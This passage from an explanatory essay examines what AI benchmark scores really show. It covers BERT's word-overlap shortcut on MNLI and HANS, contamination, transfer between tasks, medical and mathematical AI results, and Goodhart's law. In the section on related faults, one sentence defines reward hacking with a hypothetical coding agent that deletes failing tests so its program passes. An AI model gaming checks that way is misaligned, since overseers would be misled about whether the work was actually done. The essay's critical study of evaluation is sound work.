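For someone reading a benchmark, however, it matters a great deal which systems people could actually build. Kalaitzidis says a benchmark fails if a system without the target mechanism can satisfy it. Taken literally, this standard would rule out every test of behaviour, since Block's programmers could store suitable responses to any of them. Their machine would even pass a test of whether performance suffers when the tester cuts off feedback, because its replies depend on what the judge types. The standard therefore has to refer to systems that might realistically take the test.

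A benchmark's size and novelty affect whether a system could pass it by looking up stored answers. A table of 1,000 lines is enough to answer 1,000 published questions. If the questions are drawn from a vast range after the system is finished, a table covering the whole range would not fit in the universe. Good answers then rule out pure lookup, but not shortcuts that happen to work most of the time.

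### Word overlap and inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a shortcut of this kind in language models. They studied natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis. The standard benchmark was MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written by paid workers and labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The strongest of the four models they tested was BERT, which Google had released in 2018. It scored 84.1% after further training on MNLI.

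McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on word overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. A model can label this pair correctly with the rule that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its own words. With the same hypothesis, the rule gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Training on MNLI did little to discourage the rule, since 2,158 training pairs supported it and only 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

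McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to separate the two methods. It covers word overlap and two special cases of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. They wrote ten sentence templates for each of the three and generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the examples and the wrong one in the rest. Guessing would score 50%, since there are only two possible answers.

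All four models got nearly everything right where the shortcut worked, but mostly scored below 10% where it failed, much worse than guessing. BERT did somewhat better than the others on some types of sentence, but scored 0% on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

People could solve most of the examples. Ordinary online workers got 76% right, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so they apparently did not use the shortcut.

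McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS. Most of the models now did very well on HANS. BERT largely lost the shortcut, though it still failed on some sentence types left out of the extra training. But its MNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the score gave little indication of whether BERT was using the shortcut.

People sometimes overstate this study's findings by saying that BERT passed MNLI by counting shared words. The premise contains every word of the hypothesis in only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, or about 0.6%. BERT must have earned most of its score in other ways, perhaps including looser versions of the shortcut, other cues and some real sensitivity to meaning. But the study does show that a model could score 84% without having learned a basic rule of inference, which is enough to undermine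 the claim that the score measured inference.

### Later models on the same tests

The result for BERT has held up. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the same type of model scores 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5%, plus or minus nearly ten points, on the word-overlap examples where the shortcut fails.

Later models differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3 did no better on HANS than the much smaller RoBERTa when both were trained on MNLI, so size alone did not seem to help. But *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists DeBERTa-v3-base, another fairly small model, at 98.5% on the word-overlap examples. If the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of those examples, as in the original set, the model must barely rely on it.

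The best evidence on recent models comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They removed all the nouns from MNLI's sentences and measured how much of a model's performance above chance survived:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 60% keeps 26.7 of its 56.7 points above chance, so R is 47. Models that answer without first reasoning in writing kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a benchmark of examples people wrote to fool strong models. A simple classifier that never saw the premise got 54.3% on MNLI, so MNLI still contains many cues that let a model answer without making the inference.

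Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested whether the models need those cues. They based new sentence pairs on text published after September 1, 2026. Some followed MNLI's style, and 148 avoided its best-known cues. On those 148 pairs, all eight large language models scored between 93% and 98%. The pairs were fairly easy, and in most cases a single volunteer had checked the label. Still, the scores are good evidence that these models can make the inference when the familiar cues are missing.

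On MNLI, by contrast, GPT-4o scored 81.5%, slightly below BERT's 84.1% in 2019, even though it scored 94.6% on the cue-free pairs. BERT had trained on MNLI's labels, while GPT-4o only received instructions, so BERT had more opportunity to learn the annotators' habits. Those habits matter when the right label is unclear. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI answers that counted as errors for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, and found some ambiguity about the right label in every case.

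Someone who relied on MNLI would therefore have overestimated BERT's ability to do inference in 2019 and might now underestimate some newer models.

### How the substitution becomes routine

Exaggerated claims about what a score means tend to build up in stages, usually without intent, as they did with MNLI. Its makers needed a task that a program could mark, and a choice among three labels met that need. The task's name, "inference", was also the name of an ability. MNLI then became part of General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a collection of tests with a public leaderboard. As Madaan and colleagues recount, developers of influential models used these scores to claim the state of the art, and researchers treated the tasks as a way to decide which model understood language better.

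Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks, including GLUE and the image collection ImageNet, as measures of progress towards general abilities, although each consists of particular data collected for particular tasks. In their view, adding more tasks does not make such a benchmark a measure of general ability.

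In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) report how common some of these steps are. They searched the proceedings of leading conferences for papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 445 qualifying papers, recording what each benchmark was meant to measure, what the task was, how its makers scored it and what they concluded.

The figures on scoring fit the first step. In 81.3% of the benchmarks, at least part of the score depended on an exact match with a stored answer, and in 40.7% the whole score did. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures show that easily marked tasks dominate, but not that the makers chose them because they were easy to mark.

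The abilities were often hard to define. Reasoning was the most common, tested by 18.5% of the benchmarks. More than a fifth of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, almost half used a definition that other researchers would dispute. Only 53.4% of all the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

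Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, a generally valid test of performance on such problems. They are more cautious about treating a score as evidence of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has separated the contributions of the three.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released on their own. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review shows that many benchmark makers did not justify inferring an ability from a task. A benchmark can still be valid without that justification, so the review does not show how often the inference was wrong.

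It also says little about what happens after publication, when other people cite the scores and can easily leave out the caveats.

### Similar faults

People often confuse proxy substitution with several other problems that can make a benchmark score misleading, because they can occur together. These problems require different remedies.

Test data is contaminated when a system has trained on the test questions or close copies of them. Bean and colleagues suspect this for GSM8K, because models did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems. A contaminated score is unreliable even for the narrow claim that a model can solve grade-school maths problems. Replacing the questions fixes contamination, but it would not have fixed MNLI in 2019, because new sentence pairs written in the same way would have contained the same cues.

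Shortcut learning is a fact about what a system has learned, whether or not anyone makes a claim about it. McCoy and colleagues mention an image classifier that recognises monkeys well but may label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars appeared with people in its training pictures. Proxy substitution occurs when someone concludes from the classifier's high score on ordinary pictures that it knows what a monkey looks like.

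Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate the effects of shortcuts from those of contamination. They searched the public training data of an earlier version of OLMo, one of the models they tested. They found the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round, but only 21% of those in MNLI. If the models had been remembering the text, they should have coped better with missing nouns on ANLI, but they did much better on MNLI. Removing nouns also reduced performance about as much on items whose premises appeared in the training data as on the others. This points to shortcuts, although the search could find only exact copies.

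A test can also cover too little of an ability. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The questions do test mathematics, and adding problems with awkward numbers would help them cover more of it. Reporting the AIME score as "mathematical ability" is proxy substitution of the first kind, from a narrow task to a broad one. More questions would do much less to support a claim about process, because a system might answer all of them by the wrong method.

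In reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A coding agent whose job is to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. The program still doesn't work, so the agent hasn't done even the narrow task. In proxy substitution, the system may have done everything the task required, just as Ben sorted the deck correctly.

### Kalaitzidis's other failure modes

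Kalaitzidis lists proxy substitution as one of five ways in which a benchmark can fail to identify a capability. The other four are:

- **Architectural indistinguishability.** Some systems are built in a way that makes the required mechanism impossible, but the score does not reveal this. Kalaitzidis's example is the network with fixed weights and no recurrence, which might still reach the criterion quickly.
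- **Context blindness.** The benchmark never varies the setting, so it cannot show whether the system is competent in general or only at this family of tasks.
- **Criterion leakage.** A system matches a human-level figure, such as a learning speed, by brute-force optimisation, and the criterion does not distinguish this from real adaptation.
- **Approximation ceiling.** Developers optimise a system for a well-defined substitute task. It then behaves like a capable system under the conditions the benchmark covers and differs only outside them, where the benchmark cannot reach.

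Criterion leakage seems to be a type of proxy substitution. Both involve a claim about a process, a score that records only the outcome, and two processes that reach the same outcome. Criterion leakage adds only that the target level comes from human performance. Kalaitzidis finds both faults in the same two tests because they record the result of learning but not the learning itself. A benchmark with an arbitrary target, such as 90%, could involve proxy substitution without criterion leakage, but it is hard to think of criterion leakage without proxy substitution.

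Architectural indistinguishability also meets the three conditions, but the better reason to name it separately is that an engineer can identify it by reading the system's design, without running any test. With proxy substitution in general, a good score leaves open whether the system has the mechanism the capability requires. An architecture that rules the mechanism out settles the question. Architectural indistinguishability is therefore the most useful of the five when it applies. But the engineer has to know that the capability requires that mechanism and has to decide whether the system is the network alone or the network with its harness.

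Context blindness is a different problem because it can occur even when the system uses the right process. Someone who has learned to work out the best buy in one supermarket is doing arithmetic, but we could not learn from a test in that supermarket whether they can do the same with a tax form. Testing in more settings addresses this directly. The approximation ceiling differs from both problems because it describes what happens to systems after developers have optimised them for a benchmark, which we cannot infer from the benchmark's scoring rule.

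## The assumption that success on a task transfers

The faults in Kalaitzidis's list matter because people treat a benchmark result as evidence of something wider. Kalaitzidis calls the premise behind this step the transferability assumption: success on the benchmark licenses attributing the broader capability to the system. People rarely state the whole inference, which has three premises and a conclusion:

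1. The system reached the criterion.
2. In the cases we know, which are mostly human, reaching it depends on the broader ability.
3. The system resembles those cases in the relevant way.
4. So the system has the broader ability.

Suppose a language model passes a medical licensing exam, and a newspaper concludes that the model could work as a doctor. The newspaper reports the score, which is the first premise, and assumes the other two.

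### Testing the premises

Whether the system reached the criterion depends on what counts as the system. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with the harness, and part of Zeng and colleagues' score came from retries. A claim that "Astra" or "Claude" passed a test is therefore incomplete unless it states the harness and the number of attempts.

The second premise can mean two things. It can mean that the task requires the ability, as translating an unfamiliar Russian letter unaided requires knowing Russian. Or it can mean only that the ability tends to accompany success. People who pass a written medical exam can usually also question a patient, but the exam doesn't require it. They can do both because medical schools teach both, so we have little reason to expect the same combination in a model that learned from text.

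The third premise can hold even if the system works differently from a person, as Block's Martians illustrate. The important question is whether the system has a way of getting the score that people lack. BERT, for example, relied on the word-overlap shortcut, which the people in McCoy and colleagues' study apparently didn't use. Researchers who had tested only people might reasonably have concluded, wrongly in BERT's case, that the task required attention to sentence structure.

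Kalaitzidis argues that a benchmark cannot distinguish a system that has the ability being tested from one that has only improved at the benchmark, because that would require a theory the benchmark doesn't contain. This is true of a single score, but researchers can give the same systems several tasks and measure whether success on one goes with success on the others. If it does, transfer between those tasks is a finding about those systems rather than an assumption.

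### Cartwright on carrying findings elsewhere

Kalaitzidis cites the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright for the transferability assumption. In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright argues that laboratory evidence for a physical law does not show that the law holds everywhere, though many people think it does. On her account, regularities appear in the laboratory because experimenters have put the right parts together and shielded them from disturbance. She calls an arrangement that produces lawlike behaviour in this way a nomological machine.

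One of Cartwright's examples, borrowed from Otto Neurath, is a banknote that the wind blows around a city square. Physicists can predict very accurately how a heavy ball will fall, but they have no model that predicts where the banknote will land. Cartwright thinks that success with the ball gives us little reason to assume that the same laws fully determine the banknote's path.

Kalaitzidis makes only the general point, in a single citation, that a finding holds under the conditions that produced it and that applying it elsewhere requires additional reasons. Benchmarks resemble laboratories in this way because their makers choose the tasks, remove ambiguities and usually supply all the information a system needs.

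Cartwright's own view allows for more transfer than this suggests. She believes that things have stable capacities, such as aspirin's capacity to relieve headaches, that can carry over from one setting to another even if other causes sometimes hide the effect. For benchmarks, this means looking for evidence that an ability is stable and finding out what could interfere with it outside the test.

### When a pass is good evidence

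Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change our minds:

P(capable | pass) = P(pass | capable) × P(capable) / P(pass)

Suppose that 30% of the systems we might test have the ability, so the prior probability is 0.3. Suppose also that 95% of capable systems and 5% of incapable ones pass the test. Out of 1,000 systems, 300 are capable, and 285 of them pass. Of the 700 incapable systems, 35 pass. So 285 of the 320 systems that pass are capable, and the probability that a passing system has the ability is 285/320, or about 0.89.

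The result depends heavily on how many incapable systems pass:

| Pass rate among incapable systems | Probability of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 |

In the last row, we learn nothing from the test, even though capable systems almost always pass. In 2019, MNLI scores were almost as uninformative about whether BERT relied on word overlap, because BERT's score hardly changed when extra training largely removed that shortcut.

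People often estimate the pass rate among incapable systems from human test-takers. An exam that only 5% of unqualified people pass may be much easier for an unqualified model trained on thousands of similar questions, and training the model specifically for the exam can raise the rate further. The probability that a passing system has the ability also depends on how common the ability is. If only 5% of systems had it to begin with, the same test would put that probability at 0.5.

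If a second test has the same pass rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, passing both raises the probability that a system has the capability from 0.3 to above 0.99. But if one shortcut works on both tests, the incapable systems that passed the first will also pass the second, and the second pass adds almost no evidence. Many high scores are therefore strong evidence only if the tests don't have the same weakness.

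### Scores that rise together

The best evidence for transfer is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the tasks look very different. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single sum could account for much of the variation.

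Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed benchmarks created since 2023, using models with scores on at least eight of them. One weighted sum of the benchmark scores accounted for about half of the variation. The 12 benchmarks that contributed most to this sum covered areas including science questions, programming and competition mathematics, and all had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30. A second component was barely distinguishable from what random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

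Half of the variation is a lot for a single number to explain, but the other half remains unexplained. The estimate of half may also be somewhat too high, because many models had no scores on some of the tests. Epoch AI filled these gaps with estimates from the five most similar cases, which probably makes the scores look more alike than they are.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, then chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores:

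score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts about 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

The formula fits fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. In a harder test, Ho and colleagues checked whether the capability numbers predict something that did not go into them, each model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the others. The capability number explained 85% of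 the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for the GPQA Diamond science questions alone.

Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully capture what a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Someone who knew only a model's scores on some of these benchmarks could still have guessed the others fairly well.

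### Predicting expensive tests from cheap ones

The same regularity has a practical use. Testing a model as an agent that uses tools over many steps is expensive. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix 500 real bugs in software projects, costs about $600. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) asked whether short questions costing a cent or two each could predict the result.

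They took 14 models with known scores on four agent benchmarks and tested them on 19 ordinary benchmarks, with almost 60,000 questions in total. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores followed their ranking on each agent benchmark, and how much the question contributed to the overall pattern of differences between models. They used both measures to select 100 questions for each agent benchmark, then fitted weights to predict a model's score on that benchmark from its answers.

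The researchers tested the method on each of the 14 models in turn. They selected the questions and fitted the weights using the other 13, then predicted the score of the model they had left out.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions using the web) | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
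| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

Guessing would rank half of the pairs correctly. Song and colleagues estimate that equally good predictions from a random part of the agent benchmark would cost about 100 times as much. Such predictions are useful to a developer deciding which of two versions is worth a full test. Their accuracy is also direct evidence that success on short questions carries over to long tasks, at least across models of this kind.

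The predictions for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest average error but also the lowest rank correlation, presumably because the 14 models scored close together. An error of two points is enough to put models with similar scores in the wrong order.

### What the correlations leave open

Eleven of the 14 models in the PACE study shared a developer with at least one other, in pairs such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 or Kimi K2 and K2.5. When Song and colleagues left out one of these 11, the method could still learn from a similar model. They warn that errors may grow for a model with a new architecture or a different kind of training. A buyer or regulator would most need a prediction for such a model.

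SWE-bench Verified contains only text, but of the 100 questions that PACE selected as the best predictors of its scores, 65 involved images, such as visual puzzles and screenshots of web pages, and only 7 involved writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding questions, so the visual questions were better at distinguishing between models. The puzzles predict the score because models that are better at them also tend to be better at fixing bugs, but we can't infer from this correlation how a model does either. A developer who improved only a model's puzzle-solving would raise its predicted score without necessarily improving its ability to fix bugs.

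Scores on different tasks may rise together because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, with individual pairs ranging from 0.11 to 0.93. After Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), the average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

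Kearns also found that a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and regarded it as largely a stand-in for size. When the analysis included size, this factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36%. But almost the same split appeared when Kearns rescaled the scores and left size out. So how dominant a "general ability" looks depends partly on the scale of the scores.

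Shared training could also explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Developers train their models on much of the same text and then work on the same skills, because customers want all of them. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve each one.

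If no developer has worked on a task, high scores on other tasks are a good reason to expect success on it in the deep world, but not in the contingent world. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its analysis, which favours computer-use and office tasks over vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

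Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores still follow the general pattern. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

### Medical knowledge and medical help

In one medical study, success failed to transfer between two tasks that seem almost identical. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models could help the public decide what to do about symptoms. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to name the medical conditions that might be relevant and choose between five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

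Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source they chose. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a health website. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When the models received the whole scenario and answered by themselves, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the group that used other sources instead of a model, but that group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

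The conversations show where the information went missing:

| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models answering alone from the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participants' final answers | under 34.5% |

Some participants left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often didn't include it in their answer. Models typically suggested about two conditions. Only a third of these suggestions were correct, and participants were not good at picking the correct ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care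 and the other to lie down in a dark room.

To see whether an ordinary benchmark could have predicted this, Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of 60%, but in several cases they scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of users' answers were correct. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

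In Cartwright's terms, the models had a real capacity, and something outside the test interfered with it. The exam scores were reasonable evidence of medical knowledge but poor evidence that the public would benefit, because an exam question already contains the facts that a doctor would have to get from a patient. All three models date from 2024, so we can't infer from these figures how well current ones would do.

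A trial in Kenya suggests that the gap can remain even when the user is a professional. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model in their records system. Expert reviewers judged the assisted group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. A modest benefit is therefore possible, though a large one is unlikely.

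On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published much more impressive results in *Science*. Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests to order. In the simulation, unlike in a licensing exam, the system had to ask for information step by step.

*"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, states that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The comparison did not include the specialists or teams of doctors who would usually handle cases as hard as the journal's in a hospital.

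MAI-DxO's simulation is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because the system must choose what to ask. But it leaves out frightened or forgetful patients, who caused much of the trouble in Bean and colleagues' study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish whether the system affects patients' health. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which can test this directly.

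### From competition problems to open problems

In mathematics, success on tests did extend to research. In 2024, AI systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five, enough for a gold medal. A sceptic could reasonably have said that this proved little about research, because Olympiad problems have known solutions, students can solve them in a few hours, and many rely on familiar tricks.

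By autumn 2026, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as a large class of problems thought to have no fast solution. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. In a later post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was also proved with the use of AI.

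Less famous results show the same ability across a wider range of problems. *Epi* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps a record of its experiments, follows several approaches and has its work reviewed independently. The agent set 120 records and, with the help of computer calculations, proved one more case of Tuza's conjecture. The conjecture states that if a network of points and lines contains at most k triangles that share no lines with each other, it is always possible to destroy every triangle by removing 2k lines.

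This history supports the view that competition scores were a sign of future progress, but it doesn't show that the gold-medal models of 2025 could have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which newer models did after another year of development. The way of building systems is what carried over from competitions to research. A list of solved problems also gives no success rate, because it leaves out the failures.

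Several differences help explain why success extended further in mathematics than in medical advice. The statement of a conjecture contains everything a solver needs to know about the problem, whereas a patient may leave out the most important symptom. A mathematical system can also try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works, because a proof checker such as Lean can reject the others, but a doctor cannot test treatments on a patient this way. Proof checking also gives developers a reliable signal to train on, while the results of medical advice may take weeks to appear and depend on many other factors.

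A correct proof directly supports the claim that a system can prove open conjectures, and the system cannot have memorised it, because nobody had proved the conjecture before, whereas the claim that a chatbot helps sick people depends on what those people do after the conversation. Concluding from the proofs that AI understands mathematics again goes beyond the result, and 25 Fields medallists drew that distinction in a declaration in September 2026.

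### Fitting the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, propose starting with the claim and asking what evidence it needs. They compare two conclusions from a system's success on Olympiad problems: that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The first requires a much smaller inference, so the same score can adequately support it but only weakly support the second.

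Their method begins by asking whether the claim is about a criterion, something one can measure directly, or a construct, an abstract quality such as reasoning. If it is about a criterion, the next question is whether the test measured that criterion or a different one. They work through the example of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry:

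| Claim based on a GPQA score | Main evidence still needed |
|---|---|
| The system answers questions of this kind well | That the questions cover the subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings |
| The system answers scientific questions well in general | That GPQA scores predict results on other measures, such as real graduate exams |
| The system has a general ability to reason | That scores agree with other tests of reasoning and don't just reflect knowledge or memorisation |

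The second row allows a purely predictive use of a test. If Olympiad scores reliably predicted results in college algebra, they would be valid for that purpose even if nobody could define the ability behind both. PACE's 100 questions, for example, can help a developer choose a model for fixing bugs, even though most of them have nothing to do with programming. Kalaitzidis's stricter standard, that a test must pick out the mechanism, applies only to claims about a mechanism.

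For claims about constructs, Salaudeen and colleagues want an account of how the abstract ability relates to other abilities and to measurable quantities. They admit that AI researchers mostly don't have one. Without it, they can identify the missing evidence in their advice for the third row, but they can't specify how much would be enough. They also say that their ratings of how well GPQA supports each claim are subjective.

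They recommend deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, and demanding more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. A claim about a system's reasoning needs strict testing and independent replication if a hospital will use the system to decide which patients to see first, but much less evidence if people will use it to solve puzzles. By this standard, MAI-DxO's 83% is a good reason to run the Boston study, and the results of that study should decide whether hospitals rely on MAI-DxO.

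## What happens when systems are trained and selected for the score

A benchmark can be good evidence of an ability when it first appears and weaker evidence later, because developers see the scores and work to raise them. Optimisation pressure is the combined effect of training, tuning and selecting systems for higher scores. It can raise a score with or without raising the ability, and the score alone does not show which happened.

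### Four ways to raise a score

The most direct way to raise a benchmark score is to train a model on tasks like those in the test. Developers don't need the test questions for this, since they can write similar ones or have a model write them. They can also raise the score without changing the model's weights, by tuning things such as the prompt, the amount of reasoning or the harness, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

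Selection can raise the published score even if no model improves. Suppose a company has ten equally capable versions of a model, and chance makes their benchmark scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if the company releases the top-scoring version and publishes its score, that score will typically overstate the model's true level by about 3 points.

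Benchmarks also influence which research gets money and attention. *ARC-AGI-3* recounts that the winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Most entrants followed this approach for the next three years. In 2024 the prizes exceeded $1 million and 1,430 teams took part. That year's breakthrough, test-time training, raised the best score to 53.5% by having a system adjust its weights during the test. The prize money probably helped here, because it drew researchers towards systems that adapt to new puzzles, which is close to what the benchmark's designer wanted to measure.

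### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody relies on them "for control purposes". People now apply this idea to almost any measure that stops working once somebody relies on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

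In the regressional variant, somebody selects by a measure that tracks the goal imperfectly, and so selects partly for the measure's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average, but not by as much as you would expect from their height. The company that releases the best-scoring of ten equally good versions makes the same mistake. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as the easiest to deal with, since we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to lower the estimate. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that nobody can avoid it entirely, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at its highest values.

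In the extremal variant, a relationship holds in the range where people observed it but fails outside that range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its highest readings accompany more damage than the lower readings would suggest. This variant is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

In the causal variant, people who use the measure intervene in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Suppose students who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, partly because some of them are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores may rise on both tests, but a student's score on one will probably be a worse predictor of their score on the other.

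In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals exploits the measure. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A company that wants first place on a leaderboard is in a similar position to the breeders.

Choosing among finished models can lead to regressional and extremal failures. Training a model for the test can lead to causal failures as well, because training is an intervention.

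### Ability plus task-specific gain

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional variant as a measure that equals the goal plus random noise. For a benchmark, this becomes:

score = capability + gain

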